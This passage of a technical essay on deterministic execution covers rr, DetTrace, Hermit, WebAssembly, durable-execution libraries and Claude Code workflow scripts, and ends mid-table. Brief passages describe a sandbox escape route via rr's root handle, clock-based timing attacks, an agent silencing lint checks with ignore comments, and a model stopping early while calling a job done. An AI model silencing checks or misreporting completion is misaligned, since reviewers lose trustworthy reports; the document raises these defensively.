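Copying is faster on replay because the kernel does less work. The build slows down most because it normally uses several cores and starts 2,430 processes, most of them short-lived. rr reaches these speeds by handling common system calls inside the recorded program instead of pausing it. Without that optimisation, recording the copy took 24.53 times as long as an ordinary run.

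O'Callahan and colleagues say storing rr's recordings has not been a concern in practice, but *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) describes the logs as quite large and proposes recording only thread scheduling and the messages between threads. In the 2017 tests, the compressed log grew by 0.08 to 19 MB a second, excluding copied file contents. That is little for a half-minute test, but at the higher rate a service running all day would produce about 1.6 terabytes. Workflow systems can keep far smaller logs by recording only the results of whole steps.

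rr is also not a sandbox. Its developers assume that the recorded program isn't malicious, and to make rr work with sandboxed programs they leave open a handle to the computer's root directory. A hostile program that knew about it could use it to escape. Someone recording agent-written code that nobody has read should therefore put rr and the code together inside an outer sandbox. In 2017 this was hard to do in the cloud, because most providers did not give virtual machines access to the counter that rr needs.

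The 2017 report also ruled out ARM processors, but rr now supports certain ARM and AMD models. Its developers must also keep updating it as Linux changes. According to a report on Red Hat Bugzilla, rr stopped working with threaded programs on Fedora 43 with Linux 6.13 or later because it did not support a newer memory call. The developers had fixed the source code by April 2026, but the latest release was still from February 2025.

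### How DetTrace makes a new run repeatable

DetTrace, built by Navarro Leija and colleagues, also intercepts system calls with ptrace, but it keeps no log. It uses a fixed rule to choose which permissible result the program receives, so a run depends only on the program, the initial files and the container's settings.

Programs rarely need the real time, but some check that time moves forward. DetTrace therefore uses *logical time*, a clock that advances with events in the program instead of with the passing of seconds. When a process makes its *n*th request for the time, DetTrace returns a value based on *n*. The values increase with each request and are the same whether the run takes a second or an hour. DetTrace handles the RDTSC instruction similarly. Calls to sleep return at once and timers expire immediately, so code that pauses between attempts would run them without the pauses.

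DetTrace draws random bytes from a generator whose seed the user can choose. Unlike `random.seed(42)`, this seed also controls `uuid4()`. But every run with the same seed would give its bill the same identifier, and a program that generated a password would generate the same one each time. DetTrace can pass real randomness through to programs that need it for security, and can log it.

DetTrace sorts directory listings by name and replaces the file system's internal file numbers with its own. It reports two of a file's three timestamps as zero. The third, the modification time, can't always be zero because some build tools create a file and check that it is newer than an existing one. DetTrace therefore gives files from the initial image a modification time of zero and gives each new file the next number in sequence.

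DetTrace lets processes compute in parallel, but they make their system calls one at a time, in an order that its queues determine. Threads within a process run one at a time, and DetTrace switches between them only when a thread starts, ends or makes a system call. DetTrace therefore doesn't support busy-waiting, in which one thread repeatedly checks a variable until another thread changes it, because the second thread may never get a turn.

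The billing script would fail at its third step, because DetTrace doesn't support network sockets either. If a developer got past this by storing the exchange rate in a file, the script could still make two mistakes, and DetTrace would reproduce them exactly on every run. The late fees could be wrong, because the date DetTrace supplies would be unrelated to the real one. The threads might also leave an invoice out of the total, because the system call that opens the invoice file comes between loading the total and storing it.

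### The Debian evaluation

Navarro Leija and colleagues tested DetTrace on packages from Debian 7, a 2013 release of the Linux distribution. They chose an old release from before Debian's reproducible builds project began changing the packages. Of 17,145 packages, 15,761 could be built normally. The researchers built each one twice, changing the time, time zone, number of processors, user settings and file locations between builds, then compared the packages bit by bit.

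Without DetTrace, no package matched at first, because the archive tool `tar` stored timestamps in all of them. After the researchers removed those timestamps, 3,803 packages matched. The builds under DetTrace did not require this step.

| Result without DetTrace | Identical with DetTrace | Unsupported | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,958 differed | 8,688 | 1,912 | 1,358 |
| 3,803 matched | 3,442 | 137 | 224 |
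| All 15,761 | 12,130 | 2,049 | 1,582 |

The paper reports success for 100% of *supported* packages, meaning all 12,130 that finished building. That is 77% of the packages that build normally, compared with 24% that matched without DetTrace. However, 361 packages that matched without DetTrace could no longer be built with it. The 1,912 unsupported packages in the first row failed mainly because of busy-waiting (876 Java packages) and network sockets (302 others).

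On average, builds took 3.49 times as long. The researchers also repeated 1,000 randomly chosen builds on a machine with a different processor and Linux version, and every one matched. They first had to correct one more source of variation, because the two machines reported different sizes for directories with identical contents.

To check that the software still worked, the team built the LLVM compiler with and without DetTrace, and both versions passed the same 5,594 tests. This is good evidence that the substituted values did no harm to LLVM, but a compiler's output isn't supposed to depend on the date. The result may not hold for code that needs the date, such as a program that calculates bills.

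The researchers also tried rr on 81 packages. It crashed on 46 because of unsupported `ioctl` calls, and the other 35 took 5.8 times as long on average. DetTrace's slowdown was comparable, but its users don't have to store an opaque recording.

DetTrace remains a research prototype. Navarro Leija wrote in 2020 that it was not as robust as it could be, and suggested allowing threads, sockets and signals without controlling them so that more packages would build. He did not expect these to make package builds vary. For agent-written code in general, that compromise would give up much of the benefit. The billing script, for example, varies because of its threads and its network request.

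### Hermit and its maintenance

Hermit applies the same idea to a wider range of programs. Meta describes it as a deterministic operating system, but it is a layer on top of the Linux kernel. It intercepts system calls, supplies seeded random bytes and presents files much as DetTrace does. The user can choose the starting date, which is more useful than a bare count for a program that has to date a bill. File times advance during the run because build tools such as `make` compare them.

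Hermit also runs one thread at a time, but it can switch threads after a fixed number of conditional branches, which it counts with the same kind of processor counter as rr. A busy-waiting thread executes branches as it loops, so it eventually gives way to another thread, at the same point in every run. Hermit does not control files that change on the host or replies from outside servers, so the user has to supply a fixed file system and turn off the network.

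Hermit's future is doubtful. A team member has written on the project's issue tracker that they are not actively working on it. The project isn't entirely abandoned. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded a change on 8 May 2025 and a week later showed the repository as not archived. But a tool at this level needs regular changes to keep up with Linux, as rr's trouble with a single memory call shows, so a company that depended on Hermit would probably have to maintain it itself.

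### WebAssembly and the functions its host supplies

rr, DetTrace and Hermit all have to intercept things that an ordinary Linux program can do. WebAssembly avoids much of this work because its instructions include no way to read a clock, open a file or contact a server. Compilers translate programs into WebAssembly modules, and an engine runs them in a web browser or, like Wasmtime, on its own. A module can reach the outside only by calling functions that its host supplies. WASI's *Security* contrasts this with Linux, where a process starts with its user's broad permissions. WASI is a standard set of host functions for things like files, clocks and random numbers.

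A developer could run Python code this way with a Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. `date.today()` would then return the date from the host's clock function, and a host that always gave 31 March would make the date a declared input. Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution* recommends withholding nondeterministic host functions, or replacing clocks and file systems with virtual ones.

Some variation remains inside the module. One source is NaN ("not a number"), the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero. The 32-bit floating-point format has more than 16 million bit patterns that all mean NaN, and which one a calculation produces depends on the processor. For zero divided by zero, Intel processors normally set the sign bit and ARM processors leave it clear. This doesn't affect most programs, but one that hashes the raw bytes can produce different hashes on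 different machines.

Version 3.0 of the WebAssembly standard, which Rossberg (2025) announced in September 2025, added another source of nondeterminism. Its "relaxed" vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, may give slightly different results on different processors. For example, one instruction multiplies and adds, and may round either once at the end or after each operation. Requiring identical results on all processors would slow some of them down.

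The same version introduced a *deterministic profile*, a restricted form of the language that an engine can choose to implement. It specifies one result for each of these cases, both the NaN patterns and the relaxed instructions. Rossberg writes that WebAssembly is then "fully deterministic, reproducible, and portable", although according to *Profiles* in the WebAssembly standard, `memory.grow` and `table.grow` technically remain non-deterministic under the profile. These instructions enlarge a module's storage and may fail if the computer has run out of memory.

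Wasmtime's documentation suggests reserving the maximum amount of memory before the module starts, so that a shortage stops the run at the beginning. Wasmtime also has settings that make NaN patterns and relaxed instructions deterministic, but both slow execution somewhat.

A time limit can make results vary again. Agent-written code may loop forever, so hosts usually stop it after some number of seconds, but a busy machine executes fewer instructions in that time. Wasmtime can instead limit a module by *fuel*, a budget that the module uses up as it executes instructions. A module with a given budget always stops at the same point, however fast the machine is.

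Shared-memory threads would be a larger problem. According to an older WebAssembly design document, if threads share memory, the values they read are non-deterministic. A host that wants repeatable runs can refuse to support such threads, but the billing script would then have to run its two batches one after the other.

### Small interpreters for model-written code

Several companies have gone further and written small interpreters for code from language models. Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21* documents Monty, an experimental Python interpreter that blocks access to files, environment variables and the network unless the host provides it. Pydantic's *Monty* reports that, in the company's own measurements, creating a sandbox and completing an agent's run took 1.2 milliseconds, compared with about 900 milliseconds for Docker on the same kind of local setup.

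Monty supports only part of Python, so a lot of existing code won't run on it. A developer would have to replace the billing script's `requests` call with a function that the host supplies, such as `get_rate()`. Willison (2026), in *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, got Monty working inside WebAssembly, which adds a second sandbox around Monty's own.

Interpreters differ on whether they also withhold the clock and random numbers. The one in Hugging Face's smolagents library, for example, rejects `import os` by default but allows `datetime`, `time` and `random`. That makes sense for security, since reading the date can't delete a file, but it means a program's results can still vary between runs. Starlark, a Python-like language for build files, withholds the clock and random numbers as well as files and the network. It also leaves out `while` loops and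 recursion, which is acceptable in a build file but would be inconvenient in general-purpose code.

### What an attacker can do with a clock

A precise clock can help one program extract secret data from another. A processor gets recently used data from its cache in a few nanoseconds, while fetching data from main memory can take around a hundred. In a timing attack, a program measures such differences to infer what other code has been doing. The Spectre family of attacks uses these measurements to recover data that the attacking program has no permission to read.

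This matters for Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs code from many customers inside shared processes. Its clock stops while code is computing and advances only when input or output occurs. If an attacker's code reads the time, loads data from memory and reads the time again, it gets the same value twice, so the measured delay is zero.

The service also disallows shared-memory threads, because one thread could constantly increment a counter that the others read as a clock. Navarro Leija and colleagues make the same point about DetTrace, which prevents this by fixing the order in which threads run. DetTrace also controls file timestamps, partly because a program could use them to rebuild a clock.

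A frozen clock makes these attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. Someone outside the service can still measure how long a reply takes to arrive, though network delays add a lot of noise. The frozen clock also doesn't make a Worker deterministic, because the clock shows a new time at the next request. The value of DetTrace's logical clock depends only on the program's own calls, so it carries no information about the rest of the machine.

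### Graphics processors and the network

None of these tools can control what happens on a GPU. A GPU can write to memory it shares with a program without making a system call, so rr turns off direct access to the GPU. Navarro Leija and colleagues ran the machine-learning library TensorFlow under DetTrace only on CPUs. DetTrace runs threads one at a time, and two training programs took about 12 and 17 times as long under it as they normally did on 16 cores. They took only 1.08 and 1.51 times as long as they did with TensorFlow restricted to a single thread, so most of the slowdown came from losing parallelism. A WebAssembly module can use a GPU only through a host function, and the engine doesn't control how the GPU computes the result.

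The network is a more fundamental limit, because the other computer isn't running under the tool. When the billing script requests the exchange rate, rr records the reply and DetTrace blocks the request. A WebAssembly host must do one or the other for runs to be repeatable. Simulating the whole system, including the servers, solves the problem only for servers that the developer can run.

Navarro Leija and colleagues suggest that a future version of DetTrace could make one exception, for downloads whose checksums are already known, for example from a lockfile. This would not help a program that fetches an exchange rate, because the rate's checksum can't be known in advance.

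The developer can instead move the request out of the agent's script and into a small, separate program that fetches the rate and saves it to a file. The script then reads that file in the controlled environment. A reviewer can recalculate the bill with the saved rate, or set the rate to zero and see what the script does.

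## Durable execution: replaying a workflow from its recorded steps

In durable execution, a long-running program called a workflow hands each outside request, such as an exchange rate lookup, to a library as a named step. The library saves the result in a journal, an ordered record of the completed steps. If the machine fails halfway through, another machine can restart the program and use the journal to get back to the same point.

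Most developers adopt durable execution for reliability, but it only works if part of the program is deterministic. For example, a workflow might charge a customer, wait thirty days and then send a statement. The server may well restart during the wait, and the firm doesn't want to charge the customer again when it does.

Temporal and Lambda durable functions, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), both work this way. Temporal has libraries for Go, Java, Python, TypeScript and other languages. Lambda runs a customer's function on request and charges for the computing time. A durable function can suspend itself while it waits, so the customer pays nothing for computing during a thirty-day wait (InfoQ, 2025). A run can last up to a year, according to AWS's *Key Concepts*.

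### The replay algorithm

Neither service saves the program's memory and resumes at the line where it stopped. They run the main function, or handler, from the top every time, and skip the steps that have already finished. In simplified form:

```python
def run(handler, event, journal):
    position = 0

    def step(name, work):
        nonlocal position
        i = position
        position += 1
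        if i < len(journal):            # finished in an earlier invocation
            if journal[i].name != name:
                raise NonDeterminismError
            return journal[i].result    # work() does not run
        result = work()
        journal.append(Entry(name, result))
        return result

    return handler(event, step)         # always from the top
```

This leaves out retries, parallel steps and waits. When a handler reaches a wait that isn't over, the library ends the invocation, and the service starts a new one at the right time. Here is a handler for the example:

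```python
def handler(event, step):
    rate = step("rate", fetch_rate)
    total = event["amount"] * rate
    receipt = step("charge", lambda: charge(total))
    wait(days=30)
    step("statement", lambda: send_statement(receipt))
```

| Line | First invocation | Second invocation, 30 days later |
|---|---|---|
| `rate` | Fetches 1.08 and saves it | Returns 1.08 from the journal |
| `total` | Multiplies | Multiplies again |
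| `charge` | Charges the card, saves the receipt | Returns the saved receipt |
| `wait` | Ends the invocation | Continues |
| `statement` | Not reached | Sends the statement |

Temporal calls the steps activities and the journal the Event History. According to Temporal, each call to an activity produces a command, and during replay the library compares that command with the event at the same place in the history.

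Unlike a replay under rr, a workflow continues with live calls when it reaches the end of its journal. But the journal records only what the programmer has put in a step, whereas rr logs every clock reading automatically.

Code outside a step runs again on each replay, so it has to lead to the same steps. AGNT5's *Determinism*, the documentation of another workflow platform, describes this rule as the tradeoff for not having to save all of the program's memory at each step, which would be slower or more fragile.

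AWS states the rule more strictly than Temporal does. AWS's *Determinism during replay* requires code outside steps to be a pure function of the handler's inputs and the results of completed operations. Temporal requires only that the workflow make the same calls to its library in the same order, given the same input. A handler that returns the current time alongside its result breaks AWS's rule but not Temporal's. In *Is this code deterministic?*, a post written for AWS, Johnson calls a similar example harmless until someone stores the time or uses it in a condition.

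Johnson advises against putting every line in a step, although doing so would satisfy both rules. Steps add delay, cost money and count towards a limit on operations, so it is usually better to sort a short list again than to save the sorted list.

### Four documented failures

AWS describes four mistakes that can break a replay.

**The time of day.** A handler does one job if it starts before noon and another if it starts later:

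```python
if datetime.now().hour < 12:
    context.step(do_morning_job(), name="morning")
else:
    context.step(do_afternoon_job(), name="afternoon")
```

Suppose a run starts at 11:50, finishes the morning job and then waits two hours for an approval. When the handler starts again at 13:50, it takes the other branch and asks for a step called `afternoon`, but the first entry in the journal is `morning`. The repair is to make the decision in a step of its own:

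```python
@durable_step
def starts_before_noon(ctx):
    return datetime.now().hour < 12

if context.step(starts_before_noon(), name="check-hour"):
    context.step(do_morning_job(), name="morning")
else:
    context.step(do_afternoon_job(), name="afternoon")
```

The journal now holds the answer `True`, so every replay takes the morning branch. However, a recorded value can become outdated. If the billing workflow saves the date on 31 March and then waits thirty days, the saved date will still be 31 March when the workflow resumes. A late fee calculated from that date would be wrong on every replay, so the handler has to read the date again in a new step after the wait.

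If the handler creates a payment's random identifier outside a step, each replay creates a new one, just as each run of the billing script did. This does no harm once the charge step has finished, because the library won't run it again. But if the charge goes through and the reply gets lost, the library retries the step. AWS's *Error handling* explains that the library ends the invocation between retries, so each retry is also a replay. The next attempt therefore arrives with a new identifier, and the payment service may charge the card a second time. Temporal avoids this case by recording an activity's arguments when the workflow schedules it and using the same ones for every attempt.

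**A list changed inside a step.** In this loop, the step saves an item and adds its receipt number to a list outside the step:

```python
receipts = []
for item in items:
    context.step(save_and_append(item, receipts), name=f"save-{item['id']}")
return receipts
```

An uninterrupted run returns the right list. On replay, the library skips the finished steps, including the code in them that adds to the list, so the handler returns an empty list. The replay raises no error because the handler still calls the right steps in the right order. Each step should instead return the receipt number, and the handler should add it to the list outside the step. A replay then rebuilds the list from the journal.

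A **feature flag** is a setting that a company can change while its software is running, for example to switch on late fees. If the flag changes during the thirty-day wait, the handler may take a different branch when it resumes. The fix is the same as for the time of day, but the mistake is harder to find by testing because a flag may stay the same for months, while the clock changes during every test. AWS gives the same warning about environment variables and settings that a program fetches from elsewhere.

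### Three ways to enforce the rule

Temporal's TypeScript library replaces the functions that could vary. According to Temporal's *Workflow basics*, workflow code runs in a sandbox where `Math.random()` produces the same sequence on replay and `Date.now()` returns the time at which the last piece of workflow processing finished. The clock moves only when the workflow waits for something, so ten readings in a simple loop are identical. The library also removes two JavaScript features that depend on when the language frees unused memory. (Claude Code bans clocks in its workflow scripts instead of replacing them.)

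This seems to me the most convenient of the three methods, because the programmer can write ordinary code and still get a repeatable result. But the protection varies by language, and developers can turn it off. In TypeScript, a developer can exempt a module from the sandbox's checks by adding it to the `ignoreModules` list. Temporal's *Develop code that durably executes* notes that the Go and Java libraries have no such sandbox. The Python library has one that raises an error on many non-deterministic operations, but Temporal says that it isn't completely isolated and that some libraries can still break determinism. deepagent-temporal's *Sandbox Tradeoffs* describes a small project that runs agents on Temporal and has to turn off the Python sandbox, because the agent library LangGraph imports modules that trigger the sandbox's checks.

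AWS's `durablelint` inspects Go code without running it. One rule reports clock readings and random numbers outside steps. It also reports loops that start steps while going through a map, because Go visits a map's entries in random order. Another rule reports a step that writes to a variable outside itself, which is the list mistake. A tool like this can find an error before the code has charged anyone, but only if its rules cover the pattern. It would probably miss a flag that the program reads through a company's own function. A programmer can also silence any warning with a `//durable:ignore` comment. An agent told to clear the warnings could add that comment too, so a reviewer should search for it.

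Run-time detection compares the handler's requests with the journal, as in the pseudocode above. AWS's *Idempotency* says the library checks the names and order of steps and raises a `NonDeterministicExecutionError` if they differ. This catches a wrong branch even when nobody wrote a rule for its cause. AGNT5 gives the example of an in-memory cache that is full during the original run and empty when a new machine takes over.

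But an uninterrupted run never replays, so violations often appear only after a crash, as AGNT5 notes. The workflow may then be unable to continue after it has already charged a customer. The check also passes when the names match but the values differ. Temporal doesn't compare an activity's arguments on replay, so a handler could calculate a different total without raising an error. AGNT5 describes a changed argument as a replay error. Treating it that way would catch more mistakes but also block harmless changes that Temporal allows.

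Even the comparison of names may have gaps. In *Replay for non-deterministic change*, a post on Temporal's forum, Kevin_Meng described replacing one activity with another while a workflow was asleep. The run finished without an error, and the person who replied guessed the library skipped the comparison in some edge cases. This is one user's report, and Temporal's current documentation says the names must match.

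The table applies each method to the four failures:

| Mistake | Temporal's TypeScript sandbox | `durablelint` | Run-time check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch on the hour | Prevents it | Reports it | Detects it if a replay crosses noon |
| New identifier | Prevents it | Reports it | Misses it |
| List changed in a step | Prevents it, since activities run separately | Reports it | Misses it |
| Changed flag | Blocks the outside request | Probably misses it | Detects it if the steps change |

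Developers can also run the comparison before release with a replay test, which executes the current code against downloaded histories of earlier runs. Temporal recommends doing this in bulk before deploying a change. The test covers only the paths those runs took and, like the ordinary run-time check, misses differences in values.

### When a step acts twice

Even if the handler is perfectly deterministic, a workflow can charge a customer twice. Consider what happens if the machine fails just after the payment:

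1. The library starts the `charge` step.
2. The payment service charges the card.
3. The machine fails before the library saves the receipt.
4. A new invocation finds no result for `charge` in the journal and runs the step again.

The journal and the payment service are separate systems, so one always changes before the other. Saving the result before making the payment would only reverse the problem, because a failure in between would leave a record of a payment that never happened.

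AWS lets the programmer choose whether an interrupted step runs again. By default it does, so a step runs *at least once*. With the *at most once* setting, the library waits until the journal has recorded the start of the step before running it. If the attempt is interrupted, the library doesn't repeat it, and the handler gets an error instead. In AWS's example, the handler then reports the payment's status as "unknown", and someone has to check with the payment service.

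The names are slightly misleading because both settings apply to each attempt, not to the whole run, according to AWS's *Idempotency and retries*. AWS's *Step* says the Go and Rust libraries make up to six attempts by default, so an "at most once" charge could still go through several times unless the programmer also turns retries off. AWS says in one warning that turning retries off guarantees that the step runs exactly once, but its "unknown" example contradicts this, since the machine might have failed before sending the payment.

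A better solution is to make the step idempotent, so that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. Many payment services accept an idempotency key, an identifier that the customer's program sends with each request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service recognises it as a repeat and doesn't charge again. The key must be the same on every attempt, so the handler creates it in an earlier step:

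```python
key = context.step(new_key(), name="key")
receipt = context.step(charge(total, key), name="charge")
```

Creating the key inside the `charge` step wouldn't work, because each attempt would run the whole step and create a new key. Johnson uses the order number as the key, which is simpler because it never changes and needs no step of its own.

An idempotency key prevents a repeated request from taking effect twice only if the other service supports such keys. When a step writes to the firm's own database, AWS suggests inserting a row only if its identifier isn't already there. Adding 100 to a balance isn't safe to repeat unless the database first checks whether it has already made that change.

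The size of a step also affects how much work a retry repeats. Johnson gives the example of a single step that charges a card, writes an audit record and sends a confirmation email. If the email fails, a retry repeats all three actions. If each action is a separate step, the retry repeats only the email.

The request that starts a workflow can also arrive twice. AWS lets the caller name a run, for example `invoice-1042-march`. If another request arrives with the same name and input, Lambda returns the existing run instead of starting a new one. If the name is the same but the input differs, Lambda returns an error. Without a name, each request starts a new run, which may cause a second charge.

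### Changing the code while runs are in progress

A workflow that waits for thirty days may resume after its developers have released new code. Temporal gives the example of a workflow that starts a timer and then runs an activity. While one run is waiting for the timer, a developer swaps the two steps. The new code calls the activity first, but the history recorded by the old code begins with a timer, so the run fails with a non-determinism error. This happens even though both versions are deterministic and either could be correct.

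Developers can safely change an activity's arguments or, with a few exceptions, the length of a timer, because Temporal doesn't compare those values. A new argument applies only to activities that the workflow hasn't yet scheduled, so if a developer corrects a wrong amount while Temporal is already retrying the payment, the retries still use the wrong amount.

Other changes produce wrong results with no error. AWS's *Best practices for Lambda durable functions* warns that runs can fail to resume or give incorrect results if developers rename a step or change what it does. Suppose a release changes the `rate` step to return euros per dollar instead of dollars per euro, and the workflow now divides by the rate instead of multiplying. A run that saved 1.08 before the release reuses that value and divides by it, so a bill of 100 euros comes to $92.59 instead of $108. The run-time check passes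 because the step's name and position are unchanged.

The usual solution is to let each run finish on the version of the code that started it. AWS does this if the caller invokes a numbered version of the function. Temporal's equivalent, Worker Versioning, keeps some machines running the old code for the old runs. Temporal recommends it over patching, in which the new code contains both the old and the new path, and the journal determines which one a run takes.

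If an old version of the code has a bug, a run that started on it will keep the bug, possibly for months. Patching can sometimes fix the bug sooner, but the old paths have to stay in the code until the last run that needs them has finished. An agent editing the code might well delete an old path because no new run can reach it. Replaying saved histories before release would catch the deletion if one of them used that path.

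### Model calls as recorded steps

An agent's loop of model calls and tool calls can also run as a workflow. Temporal tells developers to put model calls in activities, along with database queries and requests to other services. In the notation used above, an agent could look like this:

```python
def agent(event, step):
    messages = [event["request"]]
    while True:
        reply = step("model", lambda: call_model(messages))
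        if reply.tool is None:
            return reply.text
        result = step("tool", lambda: run_tool(reply))
        messages = messages + [reply, result]
```

The journal saves each of the model's replies, so the model doesn't have to be deterministic. The handler's choices depend only on these saved replies, so a replay follows the same steps, even if the developer didn't know in advance how many there would be. If the machine fails after forty model calls, the next invocation reads those forty replies from the journal and starts calling the model at the forty-first.

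The model call and the tool call should be separate steps. If one step asked the model how much to refund and then made the refund, a retry would ask the model again, and it might choose a different amount. With two steps, the retry uses the saved amount, but the refund tool still needs an idempotency key.

Agent libraries can divide the work into steps automatically. Pydantic's add-on for Lambda durable functions, for example, records every model request and tool call as a step. Developers can choose retry settings for each tool, so a payment tool can have stricter ones than a search tool. Pydantic notes that when a run resumes, the new invocation has its own trace, which lists only the steps that ran in that invocation, so a reviewer who opens only the last trace will miss the steps completed earlier.

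Large outputs can also be a problem. Depot, a company that uses the AWS service, quickly ran into the 256 KB limit on each saved result. Most model replies are much smaller, but a tool that returns a long log file could exceed the limit. The developer could store the file elsewhere and put its address in the journal, but a replay would then depend on nobody changing or deleting the file.

A journal like this can also serve as test data, since it contains every model reply and tool result from a real run. A reviewer can use it to see which tool the agent called and what it returned, but not whether the refund was justified.

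### How often coding agents break the rules

Agents also write workflow code, and the evidence on how often they break these rules is anecdotal. *Codex CLI for Temporal Workflow Development*, a guide to using OpenAI's coding agent with Temporal, claims that AI-generated code "frequently violates" them by putting network requests or clock readings directly in workflows, but it gives no counts. One of its examples, `Date.now()` in a TypeScript workflow, is safe according to Temporal's documentation because the sandbox replaces it.

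The claim is still plausible. The billing script reads the clock, creates a random identifier and fetches a rate in its first few lines, and each of those would be a mistake in the body of a workflow. All three are normal in ordinary Python, so a model has probably seen them far more often than the durable versions. The guide recommends listing the rules in `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions that the agent reads before it starts. A listing on skills.sh describes a similar set of instructions for AWS durable functions, with a separate file on replay. Both suggest that developers expect agents to need reminding, but neither measures how often agents make these mistakes or how much the reminders help.

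This would be fairly simple to measure. Researchers could give several agents the same workflow tasks, with and without the written rules, and run each program once without interruption. They could then stop it after every step and replay it with a different time, different flags and an empty cache. They would have to compare the final results as well as count errors, because the empty list and the inverted exchange rate don't raise any errors. A team with a single agent-written workflow can run the same test before release, using a fake payment service that counts the charges.

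## Claude Code workflow scripts: agent-written code without a clock

In May 2026 Anthropic released dynamic workflows, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code. Claude writes a workflow, a short JavaScript program that directs other agents (subagents), and a separate program, the runtime, executes it. Claude usually writes a workflow for a single task, and the workflow may run before anyone has read it.

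Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains that a workflow script holds the loops, branches and intermediate results, and Claude receives only the final answer. Without a workflow, Claude decides turn by turn which subagent to start next, and every result goes into its context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once.

### A script and its subagents

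Suppose a firm has negotiated a separate contract with each customer, so someone has to read the contract to work out a late fee. Asked for a workflow, Claude might write this:

```javascript
export const meta = {
  name: 'check-late-fees',
  description: 'Work out and review the late fee on every unpaid invoice',
}

const found = await agent('List the files in unpaid/.', { schema: FILE_LIST })

const results = await pipeline(found.files,
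  file => agent(`Read the contract for ${file}. What is the late fee on ${args.date}?`),
  fee => agent(`Look for mistakes in this late fee: ${fee}`),
)

return results.filter(Boolean)
```

`FILE_LIST` stands for a description of the answer's format. Each call to `agent()` starts one subagent with the given prompt. `pipeline()` passes each file through both stages, so one subagent works out the fee and another reviews it. `parallel()` runs several tasks at the same time and waits for all of them to finish.

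The script has no direct access to files or the shell, so it has to start a subagent even to list the `unpaid` directory. It also can't load modules, and a script that contains `import()` fails before the run starts. By default at most 16 subagents run at once, and a single run can start at most 1,000.

In the earlier notation, the script's input *x* consists almost entirely of `args`, which holds whatever the user passes in at the start, and the subagents' answers. The first billing script read the clock, the directory, a random identifier and an exchange rate directly, but a workflow script has to get them all from `args` or a subagent. These values can still vary between runs. For example, the subagent that lists the files may return them in a different order, so sorting the names is still a good idea.

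### Why the plan is in code

Anthropic's stated reasons have more to do with the model's reliability than with reproducibility. *A harness for every task* (2026), by two engineers who work on Claude Code, lists three problems that become more likely the longer Claude works on a complex task in one context window. Claude may stop early and call the job done, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It tends to prefer its own findings when asked to check them. It can also lose track of the original request, especially after summarising the conversation to save space, because the summary may leave out instructions such as "don't do X".

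A loop in a script deals with the first problem directly, since it goes through all 50 items even if the model would have stopped early. Giving the review to a separate subagent may reduce the second, although the reviewer is often the same model and may make the same mistakes. The post illustrates these problems with examples but doesn't measure how much a script helps.

Jarred Sumner used several workflows to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* reports that the port produced roughly 750,000 lines of Rust, took eleven days from first commit to merge, and passed 99.8% of the existing tests. Hundreds of subagents worked in parallel, with two reviewers on each file.

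### The ban on clocks and random numbers

Inside a workflow script, `Date.now()`, `Math.random()` and `new Date()` without arguments throw an error. Anthropic says it bans them so that a relaunched run repeats the same `agent()` calls. This is the replay problem from durable execution, with each `agent()` call as a recorded step. *Journal & resume*, which documents an independent imitation of the feature, gives the same reason for its own ban.

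A script that needs the date has to take it as an argument, as `check-late-fees` does with `args.date`. Temporal's TypeScript library instead supplies a repeatable clock. The JavaScript runtime that *workflow globals* describes does the same, and also replaces `Math.random()` with a seeded generator. Supplying repeatable versions is more convenient for a programmer, but that matters less when a model writes the script, because it can rewrite a rejected line in seconds.

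Unlike replacement, the ban also makes the date a declared input, so a reviewer can see which day the fees are for and run the script for another day. The error appears the first time the offending line runs, whereas many of the mistakes in the previous section stayed hidden until a replay.

The ban covers only the script. A subagent can still run the `date` command in a shell, and it probably would if asked for the late fee "as of today".

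### Which subagents run again

The runtime saves each subagent's result as the run progresses. If the user stops a run and asks Claude to relaunch it, the runtime replays it in the order in which the subagents started. Anthropic gives these rules:

- A completed subagent returns its saved result.
- The first subagent whose prompt has changed runs again, and so does every subagent after it.
- A failed subagent runs again, and so does every subagent that started after it.
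- A subagent that was still running when the user stopped the whole run starts over.

Anthropic's own example has a script that starts A, B, C and D in that order:

| What happened | Reused | Run again |
|---|---|---|
| B failed | A | B, C, D |
| Someone edited the script to start A, C, B, D | A | C, B, D |

In the first case, C and D run again even if they had finished. In the second, C's prompt is unchanged, but C now comes second, where B was in the earlier run, so the runtime stops using saved results at that point.

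If the second of 80 subagents fails, a relaunch reruns it and the 78 after it, which can be expensive. Stopping one subagent from the progress view counts as a failure, but stopping the whole run does not. Under these rules, a user who wants to interrupt one slow subagent and relaunch later would keep more results by stopping the whole run.

Anthropic doesn't explain why a failure discards later results. A plausible reason is that subagents can share files, so C may have read something that B wrote even though the script passed nothing from B to C. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rule for a stopped run is more lenient.

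AWS and Temporal treat a mismatch between the code and the journal as an error. Claude Code instead discards the remaining results and continues with live subagents. This keeps the run from getting stuck, but a subagent that had already edited a file or sent a message may do so again.

Comparing prompts catches changed values, which Temporal's check misses. In `check-late-fees`, the reviewer's prompt contains the fee, so a different fee changes the prompt and triggers a new review. But the fee prompt contains only the name of the invoice file, not the contract's text. If someone corrects a contract after stopping the run, the prompt stays the same and the relaunch returns the fee from the old contract.

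For a while, Claude could also be told, wrongly, that a relaunch after a failed call would return every finished subagent's result. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* lists a fix for this bug in version 2.1.326, from November 2026. Claude now sees how many results the runtime reused and where reuse stopped.

The saved results belong to the session that started the run. Someone can reopen that session later and continue the run, but a colleague who copies the repository gets the script without the results and must start from the beginning. The feature therefore offers replay but not reproducibility, as defined earlier.

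### Whether completion times can change the order

The resume rules depend on the order in which subagents start, and a script doesn't always fix that order. *Claude Code Workflow Tool*, an independent guide to the scripts' functions, notes that `pipeline()` has no barrier between stages, so the review of one invoice can start as soon as it has a fee, even if other invoices' fees are still missing.

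Take two invoices, X and Y. Both fee subagents start at once, and Y's finishes first, so Y's review starts before X's. On a relaunch, both saved fees come back almost immediately, and X's review may start first because X comes first in the list:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
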